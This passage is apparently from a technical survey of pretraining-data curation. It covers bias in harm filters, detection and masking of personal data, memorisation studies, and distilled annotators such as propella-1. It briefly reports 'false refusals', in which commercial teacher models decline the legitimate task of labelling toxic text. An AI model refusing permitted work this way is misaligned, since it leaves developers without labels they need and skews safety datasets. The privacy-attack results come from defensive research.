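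These counts include every label except "safe", so they are not shares of harmful text. The token counts include the whole document even if only one paragraph is a problem. Nobody checked the labels on this archive against human judgement. The result for universities is surprisingly low, given that universities publish a lot of history and historical discussion of sensitive topics is the rubric's example of "mild concerns". If only one document in a thousand gets any label other than "safe", the annotator probably labels most such discussions "safe". That protects them from deletion, but it also means that the annotator applies "mild concerns" more narrowly than the rubric does.

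*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a third, similar estimate. It used a classifier to score the severity of harm in a large corpus, and 4.7% of documents scored 3 or higher, which counted as harmful. When documents with a score of 3 were relabelled, 85% scored below 3. The three estimates agree less than they seem to, because one includes mild concerns, another counts only toxic pages, and the third is clearly too high.

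### Whose text the filters remove

Dodge and colleagues audited C4 and found that a blocklist removed documents in some dialects far more often than in others. It was also more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of the removed documents, they found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

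For the AAAI conference, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, extended this work to other kinds of filter. They surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found eight strategies:

- using only established sources, such as Wikipedia
- starting from links that people recommended
- quality classifiers
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and other rules
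- lists of blocked web addresses
- human review
- internal safety policies

For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, the reports mentioned no strategy. Recent reports tended to give less detail than earlier ones.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. Software found the names of people and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that lists gender and place of birth. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample, in four groups. "Post-colonial" here includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The filters removed these shares of the mentions:

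| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
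| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Each of the five harm filters had its highest removal rate for a group of women, and some relative gaps were wide. The profanity classifier removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically increase the under-representation of women, but the absolute effect is small. On these figures, C4's blocklist would lower women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, while the filter based on Reddit links would raise it to 24.7%. Post-colonial origin showed no comparable pattern. The method counts only people with a Wikidata entry, so it misses private individuals and references to whole communities.

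Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, so some of that text was probably explicit. But the slur list's most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", which also occur in ordinary history and biography. The most frequent matches for C4's blocklist included "dick", which is also a man's first name.

Both quality filters increased the proportion of sentences that a harm filter had flagged, so they did not serve as safety filters. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

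In their later study, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues looked at words for groups as well as names. C4's blocklist flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, against 49% for cisgender people, and 61% for women against 47% for men. They calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the rates compare groups but do not show how much text a filter removes overall. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. That figure is probably too high for flagged text in general, because the researchers chose many of the sentences for the systems' disagreement on them. The students saw each sentence without the surrounding page, and they agreed with each other only moderately after correction for chance.

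### Whether the cost is acceptable

A developer could reasonably accept some of this loss. Removing explicit text about pornographic actors reduces mentions of women, but Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that this is not necessarily bad. Some of the text also demeans the people it mentions. The two students marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities. Filtering may also have substantial benefits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering training data is effective against some unwanted capabilities and can make models with public weights harder to tamper with. The report also warns of filtering errors and cultural bias.

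The case for filtering is weaker when the lost text is hard to replace. A web-scale corpus can lose 4% of its film biographies with little effect, but it may contain few frank pages on the sexual health of a small minority. Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained without text by and about minorities will work poorly for them. The effect on the model therefore depends on which pages a filter removes, and an overall removal rate does not show this.

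Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest using filters to direct human reviewers to doubtful pages. Reviewers could check only a sample, because 4% of the 496 million German pages in FineWeb2 is about 20 million. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often each filter flags text about different groups, consult members of those groups, and test filters on text about them. Publishing the rates is the easiest of these steps and would let outsiders spot a term like "married to" before anyone trains a model on the filtered data.

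### When the teacher model refuses

Commercial teacher models sometimes refuse to process harmful text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a false refusal when a model declines a legitimate task because the input is toxic. Labelling hate speech so that a developer can remove it is such a task.

Refusals disproportionately remove the documents that an annotator needs as examples of "harmful" and "illegal". These are already rare, so losing them makes it harder to assign those labels accurately. Idahl and colleagues found that the content filters of commercial services sometimes blocked problematic documents, so they labelled a small subset by hand. Hand-labelling supplies missing examples, but it is slow and exposes people to disturbing material. It also cannot cover everything, because possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in many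 countries.

Other researchers have chosen solutions that take less work. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), an experiment in which models edited human writing, used another model to detect refusals and dropped those texts. That was reasonable for the experiment, but an annotator trained on data filtered this way would see too few severe cases. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) counted a triggered safety filter as a label of "hate". If a service blocks a news report because it quotes a slur, this method labels the report as hate speech, and an annotator trained on such labels would learn the same mistake.

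Idahl and colleagues warn that propella-1's safety labels do not replace dedicated content moderation systems and should be one signal among many. They also note that someone could use the published labels to find harmful documents rather than remove them. The release contains only labels and one-sentence descriptions, which limits that risk, but each record includes an identifier that links it to the original text.

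## Labelling and removing personal data

Harmful content often runs through a whole page, but personal data (PII) may take up only a few words. In the garage's report on the stalling van, it consists of the owner's name and mobile number. Developers can have an annotator flag the whole document and then keep or drop it, or they can use a detector to find each run of words that contains personal data, called a span, and mask only those words.

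### Flags and spans

A flag takes little extra compute if an annotator already reads the document for other labels, because it adds only one field to the output. Flagging suits pages that consist mostly of personal data, such as a leaked customer database, where masking would leave nothing worth reading. It also suits pages that masking cannot make anonymous. For example, a medical case history without a name can still identify a patient through her age, her town and a rare disease.

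Masking suits pages like the van report, where the personal data is incidental. Masking is the harder task because the detector has to find every span of personal data and get its boundaries right. If it masks a first name but leaves the surname, the person can still be identified.

Dropping every flagged page can waste a lot of text. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages made public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Human annotators found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages, or 4.0%, and on most of these it covered less than 2% of the page. Some kinds of document would also be lost disproportionately. In a sample of the collection's résumés, 43.6% contained a date of birth, so the filter would remove nearly half of them or more. On the web, it would probably affect personal blogs, forums and local news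 most.

Developers can also remove a part of a document that is larger than a span. In a collection of e-mails, *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) deleted only the headers that contained repeated addresses and kept the messages.

A developer who masks a span must choose what to replace it with. A placeholder such as "[PHONE]" is simple, but a model that reads many placeholders may learn to write them. Larson and Leach instead inserted an invented value of the same type and format, and used the same value wherever the original recurred on a page. This partly protects even the numbers that the annotators missed, because a reader can no longer tell which ones are real. However, an invented phone number may belong to somebody. In a test on 445 résumés, replacement did not change the document type that a classifier predicted for any page. Language models learn from the exact words, though,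 so the effect of replacement on them would need a separate test.

### The yes/no label in propella-1

Idahl and colleagues' propella-1 gives each document a yes/no label for information that could identify private individuals. A document gets a "yes" if it contains a private person's name, an e-mail address, a phone number, a physical address or an identification number such as a passport number. Financial account details and medical information about an identifiable person also count. The label covers individual records but not statistics about groups.

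The rubric makes exceptions based on context. The names of public figures, such as politicians, celebrities and chief executives, do not trigger the label. The names and institutional e-mail addresses of academic authors usually don't either, but a personal e-mail address in a forum does.

The rubric has no explicit rule for business contacts. It lists phone numbers and addresses, so a plumber's contact page would be flagged, but its aim of protecting private individuals suggests the page should not be. Larson and Leach decided in advance to count home addresses and home phone numbers but not business ones, which appear on every letterhead. They also ignored names that stood alone, because most names in the collection were not sensitive. propella-1 counts a private person's name by itself, so it would probably flag far more than 4% of the same pages.

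These rules also differ from the law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The definition has no exception for famous people or for information that is already public.

| Page | propella-1's rules | GDPR definition |
|---|---|---|
| News report on a minister's divorce | No personal data | Personal data |
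| Research paper with its author's university e-mail address | Usually no personal data | Personal data |
| Large shop's page with a general enquiries number | Unclear | Not personal data |
| Account of an illness suffered by "the only dentist" in a named village | Unclear, because the page gives no name | Personal data, if readers can work out who she is |
| Local history that names a farmer who died in 1890 | Personal data | Not personal data, because he is dead |

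A corpus can therefore contain a great deal of personal data in the legal sense even after a developer has dropped every flagged page. Legal definitions also vary between jurisdictions. California's privacy law, for example, excludes much publicly available information. The GDPR permits some uses of personal data but gives people rights to see, correct and erase data about themselves. A yes/no label is little help to a developer answering a request under these rights, because it doesn't record whose data the document contains.

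### How span detectors work

The simplest detectors are regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. A pattern for e-mail addresses matches a run of characters without spaces, followed by an @ sign and a domain name. US Social Security numbers are harder to detect because many product codes also have nine digits, so detectors often flag a number only if a keyword such as "SSN" appears nearby.

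Many identifiers also differ by country. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) covered about 336 types of personal data across 13 combinations of language and country. Polish and Vietnamese passport numbers have different formats, and India and Poland use different names for their tax numbers. People also find labelling difficult. Two labellers could disagree about where a span ended or which type it was, and the team sent texts with less than 85% agreement for arbitration.

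Because names have no fixed pattern, detectors find them with named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled sentences marks the words that refer to people, places and organisations. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, combines such a model with pattern matching. A general name recogniser marks the names of presidents and private citizens alike, so it can't apply propella-1's exception for public figures. GLiNER, another small model, takes as input descriptions of the types to find, such as "phone number", so a developer can add a type without training a new model.

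### Four detectors on scanned documents

Larson and Leach tested Presidio and three commercial services on 1,773 documents that people had already labelled. For each type of personal data, they measured the share of documents containing it in which the detector found it:

| Type | Presidio | Google DLP | Amazon Comprehend | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 97% | 93% | 77% | 70% |
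| Age | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Date of birth | not covered | 82% | not covered | not covered |
| Sex or gender | not covered | 100% | not covered | not covered |

None of the four tools covered the other seven types that the annotators recorded: place of birth, marital or parental status, home address, home telephone number, citizenship, religion and health. Some find addresses and phone numbers, but they don't distinguish a home from an employer's office.

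The Social Security numbers that the detectors missed often lacked a nearby keyword. On some forms, the keyword was in a column heading far above the number. In some biographical sketches, the number appeared in brackets after the person's name.

These figures measure only recall, which a detector can raise by flagging every nine-digit number. The documents are also American paperwork from before 2007, when employers routinely used Social Security numbers to identify staff, so results on web pages could be quite different.

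Presidio's 97% is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. On *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, it found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio also found only 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. Running models as large as these over a web corpus would cost too much, so developers have reason to want small detectors that use context.

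### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind that anyone can download. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token. Each layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and sends each token through four of them.

The team first trained Privacy Filter as an ordinary language model. They then changed it to use the text after a token as well as the text before it, and replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that assigns labels. It can therefore label a whole text in one pass, which is much faster than generating an answer token by token.

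It looks for eight categories: private people's names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of a span, or as a whole span by itself. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 33.

The most probable label for each token may not fit with its neighbours. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the two words of "Ben Morgan":

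| Word | Begins a name | Ends a name | Whole name | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Morgan | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Privacy Filter's decoder selects the most probable valid sequence of labels. Taking the most probable label for each word separately would begin a name at "Ben" and treat "Morgan" as ordinary text, which is invalid because the name never ends. Beginning a name at "Ben" and ending it at "Morgan" has a probability of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, while treating "Ben" as a whole name and "Morgan" as ordinary text has a probability of 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. The decoder therefore selects the first sequence, which masks both words.

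In general, for a text of *n* tokens, the decoder looks for the valid sequence of labels *y* with the highest value of

start(*y*₁) + Σ *s*(*t*, *y*ₜ) + Σ *b*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ) + end(*y*ₙ).

Here *s* is the model's score for a label at token *t*, and *b* is a bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best sequence without listing every possible one, because at each token it keeps only the best sequence that ends in each label. Users can adjust *b* through six settings. A larger bonus for starting a span makes the detector mask more text, which tends to raise recall and lower precision.

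The team tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic dataset in six European languages, before and after correcting its labels. These scores count tokens:

| Test labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| After correction | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% |

The scores before correction already include some automatic repairs to the labels. For the main correction, GPT-5.4 reviewed spans that Privacy Filter had flagged but the dataset had not labelled. It classified about 10,000 of them as real personal data, and human reviewers agreed with it on all 100 they checked. Excluding those spans removed roughly half of the apparent false alarms. The team did not correct labelled spans that Privacy Filter had missed, because GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers on only 85% of those.

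The higher precision is therefore credible, but the recall is less certain. The review did not cover personal data that both the dataset's labels and Privacy Filter missed. A dataset that lacks 10,000 labels probably lacks others too, so true recall could be below 98%.

Recall also depends on the surrounding words. In short English test sentences, Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "this is my home landline number", but only 32% of numbers that stood alone. For addresses, the figures were 41% and 21%. This is a serious weakness for web text, where contact details often appear in a footer without an introductory phrase.

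The detector also misses more personal data when the clue that identifies it is far away. In one test, a text introduced a code word for an account number and gave the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. The team suggests that the training data contained too few such cases, but the detector's design may also limit how far away a clue can be. Within a layer, each token can use only the 128 tokens on either side. If all eight layers have this window, a clue more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens away cannot affect the label, even though the detector accepts texts of 128,000 tokens.

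Independent tests gave much lower scores. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the detector on 32 benchmarks and counted a span as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly. F1 was 86% on one synthetic dataset of personal data, but 46% on medical questions and 45% on legal ones. On the medical questions, recall was 82% but precision was 32%.

Part of the low precision comes from a difference in definitions. De Bourcy and colleagues point out that the medical and legal dataset labels only information about the person asking the question, so flagging a relative's name counts as a false alarm. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the dataset's training texts adapted Privacy Filter to this definition and raised its token-level F1 from 55% to 96%. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) reports a similar effect with a rival detector. At the same rate of false alarms,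 that detector found 60% of driver's licence numbers under a benchmark's original labels and 95% under revised ones.

Privacy Filter's accuracy also varies by language. On a benchmark of people's names, Uppala measured an F1 of 40% in English, 4% in Farsi and 3% in Ukrainian. Some of the misses are intentional, because many people in the benchmark's encyclopedic text are famous and OpenAI trained the filter to mark only private individuals, but this does not explain the gap between languages. OpenAI's synthetic tests gave a recall of 89% in Russian and 86% in Arabic, so the result depends heavily on the text. A developer with a multilingual corpus would have to label a sample of it to measure how well the filter works on that corpus.

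### What models memorise

A model can memorise personal data in its training corpus and reveal it to users. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured this risk by pretraining pairs of models on the same web text. One model in each pair also trained on inserted documents, including invented biographies with details such as a birthday, a university and an e-mail address. The team randomly assigned each document to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

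Repetition greatly increased memorisation. When a biography appeared 16 times among 100 billion training tokens, an attacker who knew most of the person's details could get the missing one from the larger model with nearly 100% accuracy. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. Memorisation was weaker when the same number of copies was spread over 500 billion tokens, and the smaller model memorised less than the larger one.

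These results help show how good a detector has to be. If someone's address appears on 64 pages and a detector misses 10% of the copies at random, about six remain. But a detector's mistakes are rarely random. If it misses one copy because of an unusual layout, it will probably miss every copy with that layout.

Removing duplicate pages does not solve the problem, because different pages can state the same fact. When the team replaced the exact copies with paraphrases, attackers could still extract details. With many repetitions of the details, an attacker who knew only the name did better against the larger model when it was trained on paraphrases than on exact copies.

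Masking obvious identifiers may not be enough either. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs under random usernames, and gave the models a description of a user and ten possible usernames. The larger model picked the right one up to 34% of the time after 64 copies, compared with 10% for random guessing. A username can thus connect a person to hobbies and opinions that a span detector would not mask.

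How much a model memorises also depends on when in training it sees a document. Models given the inserted documents only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while models given them in the last quarter memorised more than usual. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest placing sensitive data early in training. This could save useful pages that a filter would drop, but it relies on the model not recovering what it has forgotten.

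### How removal affects other people's data

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that later training can bring such data back. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text containing real e-mail addresses from the archive of the collapsed energy company Enron. Each address appeared once. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts from Common Crawl and searched its output for the addresses.

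The model did not output some addresses soon after training on them, but did after it had trained on other text. The main cause was that the later text contained names that were also in the addresses. When the team removed the later passages with matching names, the model output only 10 of 177 such addresses.

The team also tested removal by deleting every address the model had revealed, fine-tuning the original model again on the remaining text, and repeating the prompts. The new model revealed addresses that the previous one had not. It took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

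Chance differences between training runs do not explain this, because models retrained without deletions revealed fewer unique addresses. The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity in the first model, which suggests that it had nearly memorised them. Deleting one person's data can therefore expose another's, even when nothing is added to the corpus.

Removing most addresses before training should still protect people, including those whose addresses a detector misses. In a further experiment, the team trained ten models on increasing shares of the addresses. The model trained on half of them revealed 57 addresses, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. All ten models had read the same tenth of the addresses. The model trained on all the addresses leaked more than seven times as many from that tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. The danger is greater when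 a developer deletes a few addresses on request and assumes that the risk to everyone else is unchanged.

These experiments used fine-tuning and only one type of personal data, so the size of the effects in pretraining is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) found a related problem in three much larger models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, that had already memorised Enron addresses. Further training on factual questions without any personal data made those addresses easier to extract, although the models refused requests about as often as before. A leakage test straight after pretraining can therefore understate the eventual risk. Decoy addresses that the models had never read did not leak at any stage, which is a reason to remove personal data before pretraining instead of relying on later training to suppress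 it.

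## Training a small annotator and running it on billions of documents

A prompt containing propella-1's full rubric is about 14,000 tokens long, many times the length of a typical web page. Sending it to a large model with every page would cost far too much, so Idahl and colleagues used distillation, as Penedo and colleagues had for FineWeb-Edu.

### From rubric to annotator

The sample of documents for the teacher models came from web crawls, PDFs and curated datasets in 57 languages. About 35% was in English, and the rest was in other European languages, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and others. The sample also included code, mathematics, and the instructions and conversations that developers use in later stages of training. This variety matters because an annotator is often unreliable on kinds of text that were missing from its training data.

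Several frontier models then labelled the sample, each using the full rubric and a schema, a list of a record's fields and their permitted values. People labelled a few documents that commercial filters had blocked. Using several teacher models prevents one model's tendencies from determining all the labels. But if two teachers apply a definition differently, similar documents get different labels, and the small model has a less consistent pattern to learn.

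The annotators are fine-tuned versions of three models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each training example consists of a short prompt, a document and the teacher's record for that document. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the record. Fine-tuning each size took a few hours on four H100 GPUs.

The short prompt has about 800 tokens and lists the properties and their values with brief descriptions. It leaves out the decision trees and borderline examples because the annotator has learned to apply these from thousands of labelled cases. Idahl and colleagues also tried the short prompt on general-purpose models, which lack that training, and they consistently did worse than with the full rubric.

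In the team's speed tests, the input averaged about 1,850 tokens per document, of which roughly 1,050 were the document itself. With the full rubric, it would have been about 15,000 tokens. The shorter prompt reduces compute by a smaller proportion than it reduces input length, because serving software can process a shared prompt once and reuse the result.

A drawback of the short prompt is that a developer cannot redefine "harmful" by editing the instructions, because the rubric is now part of the model's parameters. The teachers would have to relabel a sample under the new definition, and the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

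### Finding enough examples of rare labels

A random sample of the web contains very few examples of some labels. Mendu and colleagues found toxic text about hate and violence on 0.2% of Common Crawl pages. At that rate, 100,000 random pages would include about 200 examples, or an average of three or four for each of 57 languages. An annotator that never used the label would still be right on 99.8% of pages, so training on a random sample does little to improve its detection of such text.

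Developers can fix this by oversampling, which means choosing training documents so that rare labels are more common than on the web. They have to find these documents before anything has labelled them, which they can do by searching with word lists, looking at particular websites, or using an early version of the annotator to suggest candidates. Each method misses some documents. For example, a list of slurs would not find a friendly forum post that urges teenagers to stop eating. The sample also needs harmless pages on the same subjects, such as trial reports and clinic guides, or the annotator may learn to treat every mention of a subject as harmful.

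Oversampling increases false alarms because the annotator learns to expect too much harm. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a page is harmful are

odds(harmful | text) = [*p*(harmful) / *p*(harmless)] × [*p*(text | harmful) / *p*(text | harmless)].

Suppose harmful pages make up 0.2% of the web and 10% of the training sample. Oversampling raises the odds that a page is harmful, before considering its text, from 0.002/0.998 to 0.1/0.9, or about 55 times. If the chosen pages are typical of their kind, it doesn't change how much more likely a given text is among harmful pages than among harmless ones. The annotator's odds are therefore about 55 times too high for ordinary web pages. When it gives a page a 50% probability of being harmful, the true probability is about 1.8%, and when it gives 90%, the true probability is about 14%.

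If the annotator outputs probabilities, developers can divide the odds by 55 or set a higher threshold. This correction is only approximate if the extra pages were selected with a word list, because those pages are not typical. It is safer to check the threshold on a random sample of web pages.

A random sample also gives a realistic measure of precision. Suppose an annotator flags 90% of harmful pages and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 documents in the oversampled mix are harmful, it flags 90 harmful and 18 harmless documents, for a precision of 83%. If 200 of 100,000 web pages are harmful, it flags 180 harmful and 1,996 harmless pages, for a precision of only 8%. A test set with the same proportions as the training sample would therefore greatly overstate the annotator's precision on web pages.

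Varshney and colleagues dealt with imbalance by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The usual loss for a document is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the annotator gives the correct label. They used focal loss, which multiplies this by (1 − *p*)^γ. With γ = 2, a common choice, a document with *p* = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one with *p* = 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. Easy documents, which mostly have common labels, therefore contribute little to training. But focal loss cannot supply examples that the sample lacks, and it distorts the annotator's probabilities.

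Oversampling for the annotator changes only the annotator's training data. It is separate from balancing the final corpus, which determines how often the large language model sees each kind of text.

### Forcing every record to be valid

A generative annotator writes its labels as text, so it could misspell a value, produce a new one or omit a closing bracket. If such an error occurred in one of every 1,000 documents, a billion documents would produce a million unusable records. Idahl and colleagues prevent these errors with constrained decoding, using a program called llguidance.

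The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Before the model picks one, the program sets the probability of any token that could not continue a valid record to zero. After the field name for content safety, for example, it allows only tokens that begin one of the five permitted values. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.40 to "unsafe", 0.36 to "harmful", 0.18 to "nsfw" and 0.06 to "safe". "Unsafe" is not a permitted value, so the program removes it and rescales the rest to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the model outputs "harmful".

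Every record therefore has all 18 fields with permitted values, and the team needs no code to check records or retry failed ones. The program also prevents spaces and line breaks between fields, which saves tokens. Records in the speed tests averaged about 145 tokens.

A valid record can still be wrong. In the example, the model's top answer was not on the list, which may mean the page did not fit the categories, but the record shows only "harmful". The annotator must also choose a value for pages too garbled to judge.

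Writing labels token by token can cause another error. Suppose an annotator gives "mixed_content" a probability of 0.40, "mostly_content" 0.35 and "mostly_navigation" 0.25. If "mostly" is a single token and the software always picks the most probable token, it picks "mostly", which has a combined probability of 0.60, and ends up with "mostly_content", even though "mixed_content" is the most probable complete label. A developer could avoid this by comparing the probabilities of complete labels, which takes more computation.

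### Three designs for an annotator

Idahl and colleagues chose a generative model because it can read long documents and write all 18 labels without a separate classifier for each property. It is also the only one of the three designs that can write the one-sentence description. Because it writes the fields in order, each label can depend on earlier ones. This can make a record more consistent but can also carry an early mistake into later fields.

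FineWeb-Edu's annotator uses a design that takes less compute. It keeps an existing embedding model frozen (unchanged) and trains only small networks, called heads, to predict labels from that model's output. JQL, a quality filter for 35 languages, also uses lightweight heads.

Varshney and colleagues built a generative annotator with 0.5 billion parameters and a classifier with 73 million parameters that works on frozen embeddings. The embedding model turns the first 512 tokens of a document into 1,024 numbers. These pass through four shared layers and then into a separate head for each field. The head for a narrow level of subject code also receives the scores for the broader level, so that a page is less likely to be labelled algebra in one field and history in another.

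The classifier was 50 times faster than the generative annotator. That comparison seems to leave out the time needed to compute the embeddings, which the team did in advance. The first pass over a corpus will therefore save less time, but any later classifier can reuse the same embeddings. The team could test new filters within hours instead of days.

The extra speed reduced accuracy by an average of 7.5 percentage points, measured by how often the main label matched exactly. The loss was much larger for some fields:

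| Label | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Timeliness | 2.1 |
| Cultural specificity | 2.6 |
| Average of main labels | 7.5 |
| Document type (fine categories) | 17.4 |
| Secondary labels | 63.3 |

Accuracy on secondary labels, which give a document's second-best category, fell from 89.3% to 26.0%. Varshney and colleagues attribute these losses to the 512-token limit. They argue that the opening paragraphs often show whether a page is news, but that identifying its exact type takes more of the text.

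The source of the training labels could also explain part of the pattern. A teacher with 32 billion parameters labelled timeliness and cultural specificity, while an existing small model labelled the older fields. The team fine-tuned that small model to make its generative annotator. If the test labels had the same sources, the generative annotator had an advantage on the older fields, where the embedding classifier lost most. Giving the generative annotator only the first 512 tokens of each document would show how much of the gap the embedding classifier's token limit causes.

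Encoder classifiers are a third option. Like OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an encoder uses the words on both sides of each token and labels a text in one pass. Developers usually fine-tune the entire network for the task, which they don't do with frozen embeddings. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained new encoders with 150 million and 380 million parameters to fill in hidden words. They found that hiding few words produced better classifiers and hiding many produced better search models, so they trained on a mix of texts with 5% and 50% of the words hidden.

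davanstrien, in *ultrabert-380m-curation*, presents UltraBERT Curation, an English classifier that takes its name and size from the larger of these encoders, as a small decision model for data curation. A decision model, as the documentation for Vitund's *cox-1-3b* explains, takes a text and a set of questions with fixed options, and returns a probability for every option in one pass. Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, contrast this with asking a language model to write a JSON record.

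A decision model can only choose from the options in the question, so it needs no constrained decoding. Its probabilities also make it easier to adjust thresholds after oversampling. As with GLiNER, a developer can try a new property without training a new model. But a short description of an option cannot convey everything in an 8,000-word rubric, so a property with subtle boundaries will probably still need its own training examples.

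| Design | Example | Longest input | Output | To add a property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | propella-1 | 64,000 tokens | Written record | Label a sample and fine-tune the model |
| Frozen embeddings with heads | 73-million-parameter classifier | 512 tokens | Score for each value | Label a sample and train a new head |
| Encoder decision model | UltraBERT Curation | 32,000 tokens in the original UltraBERT | Probability for each option | Describe the options, and fine-tune if necessary |

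Published accuracy figures for the three designs are not comparable, because they come from different rubrics and test documents. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuned encoders matched much larger generative models on well-defined tasks. They also found that their encoders stopped improving on such tasks after 1 to 2 trillion training tokens, whereas a generative model they tested kept improving. Encoders are therefore a good choice for simple, clearly defined labels, but this evidence does not show how well they would label properties such as reasoning.

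Developers can also combine small models in a cascade, in which the fastest model usually handles the easy cases and passes the rest on. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) started with a large model that follows a written specification to turn raw HTML into training text or discard the page, then distilled it into a cascade of fastText, a 26-million-parameter transformer and a 68-million-parameter encoder. The cascade agreed with the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page, and produced a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. But this figure covers only one kind of decision, and high overall agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on rare labels. If a kind of page makes up 0.2% of the web, a cascade could miss every such page and lose only 0.2 percentage points of agreement.

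### Long documents

An annotator's input limit can cut off much of a long document. Varshney and colleagues estimate that their embedding model saw only about 5% of a document's content. With a 512-token limit, this implies documents of around 10,000 tokens, far longer than most web pages. In the archive of German university websites, Idahl and colleagues found a median length of 337 tokens for web pages and 1,292 for PDFs. The same limit would cover more than half of those web pages completely, but only 40% of a PDF of median length. The 5% figure is probably an average dominated by a few very long documents.

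To save time, software often limits an encoder to less text than it can accept. A quality classifier from NVIDIA, built on the DeBERTa encoder, reads at most 6,000 characters by default, or roughly 1,000 English words. A classifier with this limit can miss personal data in the footer of a long page or a violent passage in its second half.

Even propella-1's limit of 64,000 tokens is too low for some documents. In the university archive, a quarter of all tokens were in documents with at least 131,072 tokens, and the annotator could read at most half of each. Splitting a long document into parts and labelling each one would cover all of it, but the developer would then have to decide how to combine the labels. Using the most serious label would suit safety, while an average would make more sense for writing quality.

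### What it costs to label a billion documents

To measure speed, Idahl and colleagues ran propella-1 on 5,000 documents, with 1,000 requests in progress at a time:

| Model and GPU | Documents per second | GPU-hours per million documents |
|---|---|---|
| 4B on an A100 | 10.3 | 27.0 |
| 4B on an H100 | 22.4 | 12.4 |
| 4B on an H100, 8-bit | 27.0 | 10.3 |
| 1.7B on an H100, 8-bit | 39.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.6B on an H100 | 39.9 | 7.0 |

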